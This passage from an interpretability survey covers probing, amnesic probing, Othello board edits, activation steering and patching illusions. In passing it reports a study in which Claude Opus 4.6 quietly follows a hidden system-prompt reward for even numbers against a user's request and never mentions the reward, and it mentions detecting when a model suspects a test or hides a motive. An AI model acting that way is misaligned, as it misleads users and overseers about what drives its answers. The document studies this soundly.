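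Zhao and colleagues' reward compares the output only with text, so, like this one, it cannot check a claim that the source network suspects a test or is hiding a motive.

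## Whether the source network uses what the observer finds

An observer can read an activation correctly and still report something that has no effect on the source network's output. Neither a good reconstruction score nor high probe accuracy rules this out. The reconstruction error $\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$ weights errors in all directions of activation space equally, whether or not later layers respond to those directions. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output.

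### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From about 393,000 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

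A probe then had to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. On one type of LSTM, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the LSTM had past-tense training and 82.9% when it had ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not have reached this accuracy by memorising verbs.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started the networks from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after ordinary training. Both figures are still above chance, which fits the earlier finding that even untrained networks preserve traces of their input.

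In another experiment, the network had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings, chosen at random, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe still detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain irrelevant information.

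The same gap appears in current language models. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find sparse autoencoder features for given concepts, such as Portuguese. Many of the features they submitted were clearly more active on the concept than elsewhere, but only a small fraction reliably steered the output. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, chose Portuguese features that had no effect in the intended direction on any of six prompts.

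### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make its output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier can no longer extract anything from them. If $W$ is its weight matrix, the projection $P$ satisfies $WPh = 0$ for every activation $h$.
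3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the stripped activations to the rest of the network and measure its performance.

Removing any large part of an activation does damage, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random removal caused counts as evidence that the network uses the property.

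They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicts words. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
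| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest positive result is for coarse part-of-speech tags. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% it would get by guessing, yet removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy (0.085), though six properties are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

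Elazar and colleagues also say that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but their control gives this claim little support. The procedure removed nearly everything from BERT's 768-entry activations, and random removal harmed word prediction almost as much. When they repeated the test with the words hidden from BERT, as in its training, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

A second control checks whether the procedure removed other information along with the property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about the same as when the labels are added to intact activations. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

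The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, so a later non-linear layer might still use any remaining information about the property. It also doesn't show how the network uses the property. To study that, researchers can change the property's value and predict how the output should change.

### Editing the board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which the list of earlier moves determines but does not include.

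Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares, with no board or rules. Its top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. They trained another network on games that started with only three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

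Probes with one hidden layer then predicted the content of each square. On the seventh layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. The board was evidently much easier to extract from the trained network's activations.

To test use, the researchers changed the activation until the probe reported a different board $B'$, in which one square had a new content:

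$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\big(p(x),\,B'\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $p(x)$ the probe's output, $L$ its error and $\alpha$ the step size. This is the usual training step, except that it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the old board.

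The evidence that the network uses the board comes from its next-move predictions, since the edit was designed to change the probe's report. For each edited board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network must have derived the moves from something like the edited board.

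Li, Hopkins and colleagues used non-linear probes because linear ones did poorly with colour labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes succeed with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and used these labels for a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer.

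| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with gradient edit | Errors with added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Changing activations along a fixed direction is simpler than using a gradient search through a non-linear probe, and it also gives better evidence that the network uses what the probe finds. The gradient search can tailor the change to each activation and exploit quirks of the probe, which is much harder to do with a fixed direction.

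Nanda and colleagues found that the network's board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the network often had all legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. In a nearly full position, a simpler rule may be enough, such as one that starts from the few empty squares. Editing the board representation after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The representation can therefore determine the moves even where the network seems to have another way of finding them, so a successful edit does not show that the output depends on that representation alone.

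Later Othello work mostly concerns whether the network represents the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the board without labels, across seven language models. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. A probe can show that such a representation exists without testing whether the network uses it. But the paper's training data are useful for distinguishing a probe that reads the board from the network from one that works out the board itself. The games follow different rules, so the same moves lead to different boards. A probe that recovered the moves and applied one set of rules would get the other games wrong.

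### Steering with an edited description

With a natural language autoencoder, researchers can specify an edit in words. They change the verbaliser's description $z$ to $z'$ and have the reconstructor turn both into vectors. The difference,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z),$$

should represent the change in meaning. They then add it to the source network's activation at the same layer and position:

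$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the added vector's length divided by the activation's length. Subtracting one reconstructed vector from the other cancels much of the error they share. Unlike the earlier experiments on evaluation awareness, in which researchers changed the activation and checked its effect on the description, this experiment tests whether changing the description changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

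Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

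Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some gave odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also point out that the edited description contained the word "mouse". The added vector may have made that word more likely without changing any plan for the rhyme.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the token that closes the formula, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit introduced no odd number, so it must have acted on something earlier than the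 choice of answer.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the network's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network now represented a penalty. Without the reward formula, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, so any vector that weakened the information about the reward would have the same effect. A random vector is unlikely to weaken that information. A more demanding test would use an edit that describes a reward for another kind of number, such as multiples of ten, and check whether the network gives those. The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

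Successful steering also does not prove that the original description was right. Adding a "mouse minus rabbit" vector might make the network write "mouse" even if the activation had never represented "rabbit". Researchers could check this by adding the same vector at positions where the description does not mention the rhyme. If it works equally well there, the success comes from the vector and is little evidence of what the verbaliser read.

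### Edits that take the network outside its normal range

An edited activation may be one that no input would produce, and the network's response to it may then reveal little about how the network ordinarily works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods shift activations away from natural ones. Some of these shifts are harmless because the network responds as it would to a natural activation, but others trigger behaviour that does not occur in normal use. The paper proposes an additional training loss that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. On synthetic tasks, a version of this loss made interventions work better outside the training distribution.

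Researchers can check the size of the edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) runs a model on correct examples of a task and on shuffled ones, and measures how far the activation moves between the two. It then scales the steering vector to that length and tests whether the vector still works. Researchers could do the same for the rabbit edit, where the added vector had to be half as long as the activation. They could compare that length with how far the activation moves when the prompt itself calls for a mouse.

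*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pairs two edits along a direction $d$ that encodes which language a text is in. One moves the activation towards another language. The other removes the language component,

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is a reference activation estimated from the data. This sets the component to its reference value instead of to zero, which should keep the activation closer to its normal range. The controls are random vectors of exactly the same length as the steering edit, as in the reward experiment.

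A random vector doesn't help show what a successful edit changed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this by keeping the edit fixed and changing the answer format, for example by giving the same meaning a different label. If the edit raises the score by favouring an answer position, its effect should stay with that position when the meanings move. Whether the effect followed the meaning varied between datasets and models. In one analysis, a component with 15.4% of the steering vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the vector's effect. Most of the vector therefore had little bearing on the result, although all of it came from the difference between the two sets of examples.

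### Edits that act through a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted output by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$. The network adds the third unit to twice the second, so the output is $x$. The first unit is not connected to the output, while the second is connected but always zero, so they call the second unit dormant.

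In activation patching, researchers take part of the activation from one input and insert it into the activation from another. To patch from input A to input B along a direction $v$ of length 1, they compute

$$h' = h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v.$$

Let A be the input 5, B the input 1 and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(1,0,1)$ becomes $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. But $v$ involves only the disconnected unit, which supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit, which carries it to the output. A steering vector does not need the disconnected unit, since adding 2 to the dormant unit alone also raises the output from 1 to 5.

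Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands milk to someone the sentence doesn't name, the model fills in "Mary". The researchers patched in activations from a sentence with the first two names swapped and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared.

| What they patched, layer 8 | Preference lost | Predictions flipped |
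|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within them removed almost half of the preference. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a signal instead of revealing an existing one. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they consider it faithful to what the model normally does.

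In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. After they remove the disconnected part of that direction, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct explanation seems to fail the test as well.

This calculation leaves the direction at its shortened length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the same is true of the direction through the dormant unit, so the small network is too simple to show whether the test works.

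Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to this signal, so one part can matter without flipping the answer on its own. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only produce one particular answer, and they recommend testing directions on examples not used to find them.

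The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they flipped 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The Othello edits and the edited descriptions both act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to be less of a problem. The Othello directions also came from a probe trained on the board, rather than from a search for directions that change the output.

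### When an edit has no effect

An edit that leaves a network's behaviour unchanged does not prove that the network does not use the edited information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks as overdetermined, meaning that several pathways can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one, another may take over, which is known as the hydra effect. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, and an obvious one is to disable the suspected pathways together.

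In the Othello network, for example, Nanda and colleagues found that the edit failed when they applied it at too few layers, though the same directions worked at more layers. They suggest that the network may still use information from before the edit, or that later layers may undo it. A researcher who had edited only one layer might have concluded that the network doesn't use its representation of the board.

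The edit may also be too imprecise or in the wrong place. In the poetry experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

A null result is more informative if removing another property from the same layer, with the same kind of edit, has affected the network's performance. The null result for phrase boundaries in BERT meets this condition, because removing parts of speech from that layer greatly harmed performance. Even so, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries at an earlier layer, so that the probe found only a remaining trace of them.
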